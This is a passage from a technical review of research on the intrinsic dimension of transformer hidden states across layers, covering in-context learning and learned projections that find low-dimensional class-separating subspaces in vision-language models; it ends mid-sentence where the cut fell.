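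Image GPT's dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in the three model sizes, then fell to about 22 by 40% of the way through the layers. In the two larger models, it rose again to a second, lower peak. The drop from 28 to 22 is compression, but much weaker than the drop from 25 to about 6 in a protein model of similar size.

Before training, the largest image model had a flat profile. In its training checkpoints, the early peak appeared first, and the layers after it fell to their low point later. The medium ESM-2 model followed the same order. Its peak was in place by step 10,000 of 500,000, and most of the fall on the plateau came between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Both expansion and compression therefore result from training, and a model can have expansion without compression.

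### Language models and the two controls

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, which could stop anywhere in a sentence, from each of three corpora and split each corpus's sequences into five sets of 10,000. They recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer.

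The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models the dimension began to rise steeply at about layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. OPT's peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second, usually smaller peak near the end, though OLMo's was as high as its first. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters had the same general profile, with a higher peak in the larger model.

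On shuffled text the dimension stayed low at every layer. Attention can bring other words into the last token's state whatever their order, so the arrival of more words isn't enough to produce the peak. Shuffled text is also in one sense more varied than real text, because any word can follow any other, so shuffling should have raised the peak if it only reflected variety in the inputs. The comparison has a technical weakness, because the neighbourhood scale sometimes differed between the two conditions. For Llama 3 on the novels, it was the 32nd neighbour for normal text and the 128th for shuffled text. This probably doesn't account for the gap, since the estimates moved so little within the flat range.

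The same control shows that low values in the middle layers can be mistaken for strong compression. The values are low there for shuffled text, even though the model extracts almost no useful information from it.

For the other control, Cheng and colleagues followed Pythia through training. Dimension grew at all layers and the peak became sharper, up to the final checkpoint at step 143,000. The peak is therefore learned, as it is in the protein and image models, but in those models the later layers lost dimension during training.

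Models whose peak began earlier had lower average surprisal, meaning they predicted the next token better (a rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.01). Models with higher peaks also tended to predict better, but the correlation between peak height and surprisal was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations use 15 points, one for each pairing of five models with three corpora. The three points from each model aren't independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

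### Profiles from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other inputs and models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last token's representations in 100-word passages of encyclopedia text. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of every model, and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

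Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, compared six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate peaked between 19.2 and 22.1 in all six, although the width of the hidden states ranged from 768 to 2,048. A maximum-likelihood estimate peaked between 23 and 30 and was between 11 and 17 at the last layer. The estimates were highest in the middle layers, although Mabrok calls this profile an "hourglass". Mabrok took the hidden state of every token in each passage, so many of the points came from the same text. There were also only about 1,800 points per layer, which is sparse for a space of 20 dimensions and tends to pull estimates down. The peaks may therefore be similar partly because the samples were similar.

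Joshi and colleagues studied the largest set of models, 28, using multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they applied the model's output step early to check whether it already produced the right letter. On questions about cause and effect, the dimension of the MLP outputs peaked sharply, and accuracy rose as the dimension fell. On science questions, the peak was flatter, but accuracy still rose most steeply after it. The peak appeared only in settings where the model did clearly better than guessing.

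Joshi and colleagues' results for arithmetic complicate this account. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension of the hidden states reached a low point. They describe the link between dimension and decisions as a correlation, and their experiments do not support anything stronger. Early output is also a narrow test because it detects only the layer at which the model can output the answer, which can come well after the layer at which it has the information it needs.

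*Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) found a similar pattern using principal components, a measure that doesn't depend on neighbours. It examined the activations of the MLP blocks (also called feed-forward networks, or FFNs) in six models. In all six, reconstructing the MLP outputs to a set accuracy took more directions in the middle layers. The layer-by-layer profile for activations inside the blocks was nearly the same across five English corpora (correlations of 0.953 to 0.990) and between Chinese and English text (0.941 to 0.993). The similarity across languages suggests that the profile depends largely on the model. Like the humps reported by Joshi and colleagues, these results describe what layers add to the hidden state and don't show how many directions the total occupies.

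| Study | Models | Vector | Highest dimension | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2, three sizes | Average over tokens | 20 to 32, in the first third | 5 to 7, then a rise at the end |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Image GPT, three sizes | Average over tokens | 25 to 32, early | About 22 at 0.4 of the depth |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five language models, about 7 billion parameters | Last token | In the tens, mostly between layers 6 and 20 of 32 | Lower, with a second peak near the end |
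| Mabrok | Six language models, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Every token | 19 to 22 (TwoNN), middle layers | 11 to 17 at the last layer (maximum likelihood) |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 language models | Last token, MLP output | Middle layers | Lower |

### What examples in the prompt change

The ordinary text in these studies contains no labelled examples, so it is of little use for studying in-context learning. To study it, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. They gave six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families up to five solved questions before the one to answer. They also tested versions of the models after fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

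In Llama 3 8B, the dimension of the last token rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16 of 32, where it reached 14 without examples and 16.5 with five examples. It then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was at the same depth for a second set of about 6,700 questions from other sources. The Llama 2 models had a weaker peak, except the 7-billion-parameter version, which had none.

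The early layers had similar profiles regardless of the number of examples in the prompt, so adding examples doesn't make these layers compress more, at least by this measure. The curves separated from the middle of the network onwards, and the dimension in the last layers was lower in settings where the hidden states grouped more clearly by answer letter.

Yet the same early layers changed a great deal in other ways. Doimo and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the hidden states and compared its clusters with the 57 subjects, using an index that is 0 for a random match and 1 for a perfect one. In Llama 3 8B, the index rose from less than 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. At layer 4, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their points from a single subject. The design probably explains part of this. The examples came from a pool with only five questions per subject, so five-example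 prompts on one subject would contain the same five questions, and this shared text alone could make their hidden states cluster. Still, the hidden states went from poorly sorted to well sorted by subject with little change in intrinsic dimension, so similar dimension curves are weak evidence that class structure has stayed the same.

Janapati and Ji extended the range to 20 examples with Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 13B on three datasets. They averaged the dimension over all layers at each prompt length. This average fluctuated or rose up to about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or declined. In five of six experiments, it was highest where accuracy was at or near its best. They suggest that further examples make the task clearer, so the model represents different inputs more similarly. An average over layers can't show which layers changed. The final layer may behave differently from the average,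 since its dimension generally fell as the number of examples rose across the 28 models studied by Joshi and colleagues.

Two studies contradict each other on whether fine-tuning gives a higher intrinsic dimension than examples in the prompt. Doimo and colleagues measured a peak of 21 in the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, well above the 16.5 with five examples in the prompt. Janapati and Ji, who included the same model and benchmark, found that fine-tuning usually gave a lower dimension than prompting with examples. The two groups used different estimators, training sets and numbers of passes through the data, and no experiment has yet separated these factors. Until one does, it is unsafe to use a change in intrinsic dimension to infer how a model learned its task.

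### An expansion where the claim expects compression

These layers overlap with those that de Senneville and colleagues describe as compressing class information. Their clearest result came after layer 16 of 26 in Ministral 3, or about 0.6 of the depth. In four of the language models that Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak in intrinsic dimension covers roughly 0.2 to 0.6 of the depth. If Ministral 3 resembles them, the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states as a whole rises over much of the range where, according to de Senneville and colleagues, the number of directions separating classes falls. Checking this would require measuring the intrinsic dimension of Ministral 3's hidden states at each layer on the same prompts.

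Both findings can be true, because the dimension of the whole cloud and the number of class-separating directions can change independently. But the profiles rule out the broader claim that early layers reduce the dimension of the representation as a whole.

A transformer layer can't raise the true dimension of the set of hidden states of all tokens taken together. The layer is a smooth function of those states almost everywhere, and a smooth function can bend or flatten a sheet but can't turn it into a solid block. The measured dimension can still rise for two reasons. First, the measured vector holds only part of the set, and attention can add variation from the other tokens. Second, estimators work at a finite distance. A ribbon one centimetre wide looks like a line if the points on it are five centimetres apart, but like a surface if a layer stretches its width to fifty centimetres. "Expansion"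 in these studies therefore means that more of the existing variation has become visible in the chosen vector at the chosen scale.

Extra directions can help with classification. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not linearly separable from (0, 1) and (1, 0). If a layer adds the product of the two coordinates as a third, the first pair becomes (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the second becomes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The linear function $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$ then equals 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Valeriani and colleagues compare the early expansion to kernel methods, a family of older techniques that work this way. The comparison is limited because a product of existing coordinates adds a linear direction but leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged.

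### Does meaning appear at the peak or after it?

Valeriani and colleagues argue that hidden states represent meaning best in the low-dimensional layers after the first peak in dimension, while Cheng and colleagues argue that in language models meaning first appears during the peak. The disagreement matters to anyone who uses a dimension curve to choose which layers to search for classes.

As evidence for the low stretch, Valeriani and colleagues computed the share of each input's nearest neighbours that had the same label. For proteins, the label was a group of distant relatives that fold alike although their sequences now look different, and they excluded close relatives to make the test harder. The share climbed throughout the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and dropped to 0.4 at the last layer. For photographs from 300 classes, it was highest at about 0.4 of the depth, where the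 larger models have their minimum. It reached 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the three model sizes, compared with about 0.003 for guessing. A preliminary run on Llama 2 70B also fits the pattern, with sentences of the same sentiment closest together at 0.3 of the depth, the first low point in a more complicated curve with three peaks.

Cheng and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state, one for each layer and task. Two tasks tested surface features, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contained. Accuracy on sentence length started to fall sharply at or shortly before the beginning of the peak. Accuracy on word content also fell but recovered after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a specific word. Three other tasks required grammar or meaning, such as spotting two swapped words or a noun that made no sense in its place.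 On these, accuracy was generally highest within the peak and stayed close to that level in later layers. The classifiers did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, so they were not just memorising. The selection of tasks is a weaker point because the researchers dropped five others, three because accuracy was near its ceiling at every layer and two because the results were hard to interpret.

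A further test looked at how the cloud is arranged. Cheng and colleagues took each input's nearest neighbour at one layer, $A$, and found its rank among the neighbours of the same input at another layer, $B$:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij} = 1} r^B_{ij}.$$

Here $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of input $j$ among the neighbours of input $i$ at layer $A$, and $N$ is the number of inputs. The value is near 0 when nearest neighbours at $A$ are also close at $B$, and near 1 when they are no closer at $B$ than random pairs. The value was high from the peak to the first layer, so texts that were close together at the peak had not been close at the first layer. It was low between the peaks of different models, which suggests that separately trained models arrange texts similarly at their peaks.

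Much of the dispute may come from differences between the two tests. A nearest-neighbour test gives every direction equal weight, so it succeeds only when class differences make up a large part of the distance between inputs. A trained classifier can instead pick out one useful direction and ignore the rest. During the peak, such a classifier may already be able to read class information while unrelated variation still determines which inputs are neighbours. Once that variation shrinks, neighbouring inputs would tend to share a label. Cheng and colleagues name the nearest-neighbour test and the averaging over tokens as possible reasons for the difference in results.

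The positions also sound further apart than they are because of how the peak's boundaries are defined. Cheng and colleagues count part of the downward slope as peak, up to the point where the curve stops getting steeper. Valeriani and colleagues say meaning is best expressed at the end of the first peak. These descriptions could refer to neighbouring layers.

"Meaning" also covers several things, which may appear at different layers. When Doimo and colleagues gave models five-example prompts, clusters by subject were clearest around layers 3 to 7, while the dimension was still rising. Clusters by answer letter emerged only after the dimension peaked, and were clearest in fine-tuned models. Neither side's account predicts the early subject clusters, though examples shared between prompts may explain some of them.

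A fair test would apply both methods to the same model and inputs, once with the last token's vector and once with the average over tokens. If trained classifiers succeed at earlier layers than nearest neighbours with both vectors, the choice of method explains the dispute. If the order depends on the vector, averaging is the more likely cause. Until then, a layer just after the first peak is a reasonable place to start looking for classes, since trained classifiers still work there and nearest neighbours have started to work.

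## Finding the directions that separate classes

Measurements of the whole cloud can't identify the directions that distinguish classes, so de Senneville and colleagues used labelled tasks to look for them. They started from the mismatch in Ministral 3 (3B) described earlier. The model classified most queries correctly, but NCC on the raw forerunner tokens was barely more accurate than guessing. At most layers, NCC on the averaged vision tokens was about as accurate as the model. De Senneville and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The class information might never have reached the forerunner tokens, or it might have occupied only a small subspace of their hidden states.

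### How irrelevant directions hide a class

NCC can miss a small subspace that separates the classes. In the earlier two-class example, one large irrelevant coordinate made NCC predict B instead of A, although the other two coordinates still separated the classes.

A projection can restore the right answer by shrinking that coordinate instead of deleting it. The coordinate contributed −4 to the score for A and +2 to the score for B. Multiplying it by a factor $\alpha$ in every vector multiplies these contributions by $\alpha^2$, which gives scores of $0.84 - 4\alpha^2$ and $0.36 + 2\alpha^2$. A scores higher when $\alpha^2$ is below 0.08, which means shrinking the coordinate to less than 28% of its size. A learned projection can therefore work by stretching some directions and shrinking others, which makes it harder to say how many directions it uses.

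Thousands of small irrelevant coordinates do the same damage as one large one. Suppose $d$ coordinates vary independently of class with a variance of 1, and each class has $N$ supports. Together, these coordinates add a random error with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d/N}$ to the difference between two classes' scores. For 3,000 coordinates and three supports, this is about 45. If the useful directions add 10 to the difference in favour of the right class, NCC chooses correctly between the two classes only 59% of the time. After a projection that keeps just ten of the irrelevant coordinates, the standard deviation is 2.6 and NCC makes almost no errors. More examples also help, but less efficiently. Without the projection, 128 supports per class would give an accuracy of 93%.

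The hidden states of forerunner tokens probably also share a large component, because each token is the same colon in the same position before a label. In a dot product with a centroid, this component is multiplied by the centroid's component in the same direction, and the result can outweigh the class signal. Subtracting the average forerunner state before running NCC would remove this error without any training. This is worth trying first in any repeat of the experiment, because it would show how much of the failure needs a learned projection to fix.

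Researchers working with text have found raw hidden states easier to classify. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that classes are slightly separable in the last hidden states when the prompt has no examples, and that adding examples makes them more separable, mainly because states of the same class move closer together.

### Training one projection per layer

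The protocol learns a separate matrix for each layer.

1. Freeze the model, so that training changes only the projections. De Senneville and colleagues chose Ministral 3 (3B) because all its layers use ordinary full attention, which simplifies the analysis.
2. Draw a 3-way 3-shot task, with the labels Rud, Baz and Gip, from one of the ten image datasets. These cover satellite images, human actions, textures, everyday objects, scenes, pets, cars, flowers, food and aircraft.
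3. Record the hidden state of every forerunner token at the input and after each layer, and scale it to length one.
4. Multiply it by that layer's matrix $\Phi_\ell$, which has 128 rows and 3,072 columns. The result $z = \Phi_\ell h$ has 128 dimensions, the number an attention head works in.
5. Average the projected supports of each class to get the centroids $\mu_k$, and compute the loss for the query.
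6. Adjust the matrices to lower the loss, and repeat for 32,768 tasks in batches of 32.

The loss for one task is

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(z_M^\top \mu_k - \mathbb{1}[c_M = k]\right)^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c_M = k]$ is 1 for the query's true class and 0 for the others. If the dot products are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1 and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. To get more from each task, de Senneville and colleagues computed this loss with the first three, six and nine supports. The whole run took 3 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU, so repeating it is cheap.

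This loss is stricter than NCC. NCC only requires the right class to have the highest score, so two directions can be enough for three classes. A loss of zero requires a dot product of 1 with the right centroid and 0 with each of the others. Achieving that for queries from all three classes takes at least three dimensions, so the choice of loss affects the number of directions that training finds.

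De Senneville and colleagues trained a second set of projections in the same way, using the average of each picture's vision tokens. They call the two sets the Text SDG and the Vision SDG.

Independent evidence suggests that a centroid rule resembles what language models do. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An et al., 2026) compared eight language models' answers on text tasks with those of six simple learning rules applied to the models' final-layer hidden states. The centroid rule, which keeps one average per class, predicted the models' answers best, ahead of rules that store every example or adjust a linear classifier after each one. But some of the other rules solved more of the tasks from the same hidden states. NCC may therefore imitate the model well but miss class information that another linear classifier could use.

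### Ruling out a leaked label

A projection could also separate the classes by finding the label rather than anything about the picture. A forerunner token comes before its own label and so can't contain it, but it can draw on earlier labels. The nine supports come in three blocks, each with one example of every class in random order, so once Rud and Baz have appeared in a block, the remaining example must be Gip. A model that learned this pattern could predict the label without using the picture. It could also predict the label by comparing the picture with earlier ones. In both cases, the forerunner tokens would group by class because they held a predicted label.

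De Senneville and colleagues tested for this by randomly assigning labels to the pictures and retraining the projections. The random labels hardly changed accuracy in the layers up to and including the one where it peaks. Correct labels gave better results only in later layers. The grouping at the peak therefore comes from the pictures, and the pattern in the blocks doesn't explain it.

### Accuracy and dimension by layer

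After projection, NCC accuracy on the forerunner tokens starts to rise at layer 6 and peaks at about 90% after layer 16, the peak layer $\ell^*$. The forerunner tokens therefore contained class information that the raw dot products didn't reveal. The 393,216 adjustable numbers in each projection can't alone explain this accuracy, because the projections for the first few layers are the same size and had the same training but didn't reach it. The improvement must come from what the model does between those layers and layer 16.

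NCC's peak of 90% is also higher than the model's 82.4%. The comparison favours NCC, because its projection was trained on thousands of tasks from the same datasets, while the model had only the nine examples in its prompt. De Senneville and colleagues do not mention holding out any classes for evaluation, so the 90% may partly reflect training on these classes.

The participation ratio of the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ measures the number of directions. For the vision tokens, it falls from 32 at the input to about 10 at layer 15. For the forerunner tokens, it is 10.2 at layer 16, where the top ten directions account for 91% of the sum of the eigenvalues, compared with 45% for the vision tokens at the input.

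De Senneville and colleagues compare $\Phi$'s participation ratio of 10 with an average of about 90, out of a possible 128, for the matrices in the model's attention heads. The comparison is loose because those matrices were trained generally on text and images, while each $\Phi$ was trained for a single task. A random matrix of the same shape has a participation ratio of about 123, so any successful training on one narrow task would probably lower it a lot. The fall from 32 to 10 between layers is more informative because the pictures, loss and training were the same at both.

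Accuracy is a second way to measure the fall in dimensionality. With all 128 dimensions, NCC on the vision tokens is no more accurate at layer 15 than at the input, so the layers in between don't make the classes easier to separate overall. With only the top ten directions, it makes 29% fewer errors at layer 15 than at the input, a gain of four percentage points, which implies that accuracy rises from about 86% to 90%. NCC needs about half as many directions to reach 90% at layer 15 as at the input, a roughly twofold compression, compared with threefold by the participation ratio.

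De Senneville and colleagues repeated the measurements on four other models.

| Model | Width of hidden state | Peak layer | Share of depth | Effective dimension at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 3,072 | 16 of 26 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 4,096 | 17 of 34 | 50% | 10.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (4B) | 2,560 | 18 of 32 | 56% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 4,096 | 19 of 32 | 59% | 7.5 |
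| Qwen 3 (4B) | 2,560 | 23 of 36 | 64% | 8.9 |

The dimension doesn't grow with the width of the hidden state. It is also similar in the Qwen 3.5 models, where 24 of the 32 layers use linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax and needs less compute. The five results are not fully independent, because they cover only two model families, the two Ministral models share a vision encoder, and all five come from one research group and one collection of pictures.

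### Where the number ten comes from

The figure of ten describes the learned matrix $\Phi$, not the variance of the hidden states. The difference matters because training can compensate for a weak signal by stretching it. Suppose classes differ by 1 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and both are equally useful. To give them equal influence on the dot products, $\Phi$ has to stretch the weaker direction ten times as much. The eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ are then 1 and 100, so the participation ratio is 101²/10,001, or 1.02, even though both directions contribute equally.

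It can also err the other way, if $\Phi$ gives weight to directions along which the hidden states barely vary. Both problems can be fixed by computing the participation ratio of the projected states from the eigenvalues of $\Phi\Sigma\Phi^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. De Senneville and colleagues call their measure a proxy and note that it may vary with the training setup. They tested this in two ways, both on the vision tokens at layer 15.

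| Training pictures | Task | Pictures per prompt | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten datasets | 3-way 3-shot | 10 | 9.69 |
| All ten datasets, loss only after the last support | 3-way 3-shot | 10 | 9.68 |
| All ten datasets | 4-way 4-shot | 17 | 11.08 |
| All ten datasets, loss only after the last support | 4-way 4-shot | 17 | 10.79 |
| Textures only | 3-way 3-shot | 10 | 9.71 |
| Aircraft only | 3-way 3-shot | 10 | 6.57 |

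Larger prompts give strong evidence that the model does not use one dimension per picture. Nine supports and a query make ten pictures, and ten vectors span at most ten dimensions. With one dimension per picture, a prompt with 17 pictures should have given a value near 17, but it gave about 11. The cause of the small increase is unclear, because the larger prompts also had a fourth class, and the loss then requires at least four directions instead of three.

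The choice of pictures matters more. Aircraft alone gave a dimension of 6.6, a third less than the full collection, perhaps because telling aircraft apart depends on fewer kinds of visual difference. Yet textures alone gave the same value as all ten datasets together, so the dimension doesn't simply grow with the variety of the training pictures. "About ten" fairly describes these datasets as a group, but it isn't a constant of the model. De Senneville and colleagues report no matching tests for the forerunner tokens.

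De Senneville and colleagues also didn't vary the 128 rows of $\Phi$ or the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. The number of rows probably matters little, as even the highest value they report, 32, is far below 128. Weight decay is harder to dismiss, because they consider it necessary for suppressing directions that carry no class signal or that the training pictures never activate. In PyTorch's standard version of their training algorithm, the weights shrink at each step by the learning rate times the weight decay, here 0.001 × 0.001, or one part in a million. Over 1,024 steps this adds up to about 0.1%, far too little to suppress those directions. If they used that version, the loss must have removed them. Other versions leave out the learning rate, and the weights could then shrink by more than half. Training again with no weight decay and with a hundred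 times as much would show whether the number ten depends on it.

The earlier warning about outliers among averaged vision tokens applies here too. At layer 15, classification is much more accurate using tokens from three fixed positions in the picture than from the others. If a few such tokens dominate the average, it could change from one layer to the next because different tokens dominate. Repeating the measurement at single positions would separate this effect from changes in the tokens themselves.

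Other ways of counting give higher numbers. When de Senneville and colleagues removed directions from the running model, they had to remove 15 to produce most of the effect. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, in a language model. Restoring the contents of that subspace after corrupting the input recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring everything outside it recovered none. The model, tasks and method all differ, so this figure doesn't contradict the count of ten, but it shows that "low-dimensional" can mean anything from a handful of directions to several dozen.

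### What "early" means

In the five models, accuracy in the subspace peaks 50% to 64% of the way through the layers, so the peak is early only relative to label retrieval. In Ministral 3 (3B), the attention heads that copy labels from similar examples become common just after layer 16, once that accuracy has peaked.

Text models can reach that step much sooner. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied the 80-layer Llama 2 70B on movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They took the main directions in which the query states varied and converted them into words. The words were unrelated to the task at layer 20, but at layer 21, about a quarter of the way through the model, "negative" was the second most probable word. A layer at 40% of the depth would therefore come before label retrieval begins in Ministral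 3 but after it begins in Llama 2 70B, so it is better to compare models by aligning their layers on the start of label retrieval than on depth.

### A falling profile and a rising one

The number of class-separating directions falls over layers where other researchers have found a rising dimension. The measurements differ in at least four respects.

| | Intrinsic-dimension profiles | De Senneville and colleagues |
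|---|---|---|
| Object measured | The cloud of hidden states | A matrix trained to separate classes |
| Token | Usually the last | Forerunner tokens, or the average of the vision tokens |
| Input | Mostly text without labelled examples | Ten pictures, nine of them labelled |
| Estimator | Distances between neighbours | Participation ratio |
| Result | Rises in early layers, falls later | Falls from 32 to 10 in vision tokens by layer 15 |

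Some of these differences can't explain the contradiction on their own. Doimo and colleagues found a rise in intrinsic dimension even when the prompts contained solved examples. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the cloud formed by all the tokens of a single prompt and also found a peak in the early-to-middle layers, so the rise isn't limited to last tokens.

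Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring both quantities in one model. They gave seven language models prompts with eight labelled sentences or sentence pairs, followed by a query. At every layer they recorded the hidden state of the query's last token, which in several of their templates is the colon before the label and so matches a forerunner token. They calculated the participation ratio of the hidden states' variance and measured separability by training a linear classifier on half of the queries and testing it on the rest. Separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. The participation ratio also rose at first, and fell only when the hidden states began to line up with the directions that produce the label words.

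This experiment uses labelled examples, an equivalent token and the same formula as de Senneville and colleagues, yet the dimension of the whole cloud still rises at first. This suggests that the disagreement comes from what was measured or from the use of pictures. In text, at least, classes become linearly separable while the total variance spreads into more directions. Yang and colleagues did not count the directions needed to separate the classes, so we can't tell from their data whether that number was falling at the same time.

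They also found that queries without labelled examples were nearly as separable as queries with them, even though the model's accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower without the examples. This fits de Senneville and colleagues' finding that random labels hardly affect how the subspace forms.

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) studied vision-language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the intrinsic dimension of the image tokens shrank gradually and then levelled off, while that of the text tokens alternately rose and fell. One plausible reason is that image tokens have already passed through a vision encoder before they enter the language model, whereas a text token starts out as a single word or part of one. Some of the fall that de Senneville and colleagues observed might therefore come from a general compression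 of images that has no special connection to classes. The evidence is indirect, because Ghosh and colleagues measured the tokens within each image rather than one average vector per image.

Another experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that these layers do important processing on images. When they replaced the image tokens at a late layer with those from an earlier one, the model's captions kept almost exactly the same meaning, however far apart the two layers were. If the intermediate layers had reorganised the images in a way that captions depend on, the captions should have changed. But captioning doesn't require comparing an image with labelled examples, which is what de Senneville and colleagues propose the compression is for. Making the same replacement in a 3-way 3-shot task would test their proposal directly.

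*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that a few principal components, often under 10% of the total, hold nearly all the variance. This compression is strongest in the intermediate layers of Llama models but in the early and final layers of GPT and Gemma models, so there is no single profile across layers to compare with separability. In Mistral-7B, academic topics were easiest to separate at layer 32, the last layer.

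Xiong and colleagues provide some evidence on how variance and class directions are related. They labelled each sentence by the sign of its hidden state's projection onto a chosen principal component, then gave language models hundreds of these labelled sentences in a prompt. The models learned the labels much better for components 1 to 8 than for components 32 to 512. In the successful cases, the dimension of each class's cloud in the final layer shrank as examples accumulated. Language models seem to have difficulty learning a distinction that accounts for little of the variance. This seems to conflict with the account of forerunner tokens above, in which the model uses a weak class signal despite much larger irrelevant variation. Both can be true if the class signal is weak only in the forerunner tokens. It may be among the stronger sources of variance in the vision tokens, where NCC works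 without any projection.

No independent group appears to have repeated de Senneville and colleagues' protocol, which they published only in September 2026. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It repeated Yang and colleagues' analysis on three text datasets and found that separability peaked in the early-to-middle layers, while alignment with the label words sharpened only later, in the final layers.

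Determining whether the two profiles conflict would require comparing three quantities across the layers of Ministral 3: the intrinsic dimension of the averaged vision tokens, the participation ratio of the projected states, and the number of directions needed for NCC to reach 90%. If the intrinsic dimension rises while the other two fall, the model is concentrating class information inside an expanding representation. If all three fall, the layers may be compressing pictures in general, and the loss of class-separating directions would need no separate explanation.

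## Testing whether tasks share the same directions

De Senneville and colleagues fitted each projection to tasks from ten image datasets at once and describe the resulting subspace as shared across all image classification tasks. "Shared" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

| Meaning | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Common subspace | One fixed set of directions works for every task | Fit one projection, then try it on datasets left out of the fitting |
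| Coinciding subspaces | Projections fitted to separate tasks select the same directions | Fit one projection per task and measure how far they overlap |
| Matching similarity patterns | The same inputs are alike or unlike in each setting, whichever directions carry the differences | Tabulate the pairwise similarities in each setting and correlate the tables |

An attention head's weights don't change between prompts, so it can compare pictures from a new task only along directions it already reads. A common subspace would let the same heads work on every task. It would not be enough for tasks to have the same pairwise similarities, because the directions could rotate from task to task without changing them.

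Training on all the datasets together can provide evidence that one subspace works for all of them, but it can't show that each dataset uses the same subspace. Suppose satellite images differ along two directions, textures along two others and aircraft along two more. A projection trained on all three datasets would keep all six directions and separate the classes in each dataset, even though the datasets share no directions.

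A count rules out the extreme form of this possibility, in which each direction serves only one dataset. De Senneville and colleagues report 90% accuracy across the ten datasets in a fixed ten-dimensional subspace. NCC needs two directions to tell three classes apart. With one direction, each score is the query's coordinate multiplied by a centroid's, so NCC can choose only the class with the highest or lowest centroid, and accuracy can't exceed two-thirds. With no direction, accuracy is one-third. Each direction therefore adds at most a third to the accuracy on a single dataset. If no direction were shared, ten directions would give an average of at most 67%, however they were divided among the datasets. Reaching 90% requires some directions to serve more than one dataset, but the count doesn't show which ones do or whether they would work on an eleventh dataset.

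### Training on one dataset, testing on others

De Senneville and colleagues recognised that good accuracy on the ten domains might result from training on those same domains. They trained two more projections on vision tokens, one using only textures and the other only aircraft. They measured the NCC accuracy of both, layer by layer, on textures, aircraft and the full collection.

Between layers 7 and 15, the texture projection became more accurate on aircraft, the aircraft projection became more accurate on textures, and both improved on the full collection. The effective dimension falls in these layers, so the directions that separate classes seem to become more alike across domains as they become fewer. A general improvement in the pictures' representation is an unlikely explanation, because the projection trained on all ten datasets was no more accurate at layer 15 than at the input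 when it kept all its dimensions. The effective dimension was 9.7 both for textures alone and for all ten datasets together, which also suggests that the domains share directions. The full collection should need far more dimensions than textures alone if textures and the other nine datasets used separate directions.

However, the texture projection did better than the aircraft projection on textures and worse on aircraft. De Senneville and colleagues conclude that training produces a mixture of features common to several domains and features specific to one. Part of each projection's advantage in its own domain may be more specific than that, because a projection trained on aircraft can adapt to the particular aircraft models in the dataset. Testing it on aircraft models left out of training would separate this effect from a real difference between domains.

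The transfer results also need two baselines, the unprojected vectors and a random projection of about ten dimensions, because the averaged vision tokens can already be classified well without any projection. A texture projection could score well on aircraft just by keeping enough of the original information. De Senneville and colleagues report neither baseline for this test. They also used only two of the ten datasets as sole training data. They did not repeat the test on forerunner tokens, so the evidence for sharing is weaker in the text subspace than in the vision subspace.

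### An alignment score for two projections

Accuracy can transfer even if two projections differ, so de Senneville and colleagues also compared the projections themselves. A projection $\Phi$ defines a similarity between two hidden states, $x^\top S y$ with $S = \Phi^\top\Phi$. They divide each $S$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then compute the bilinear distortion error (BDE):

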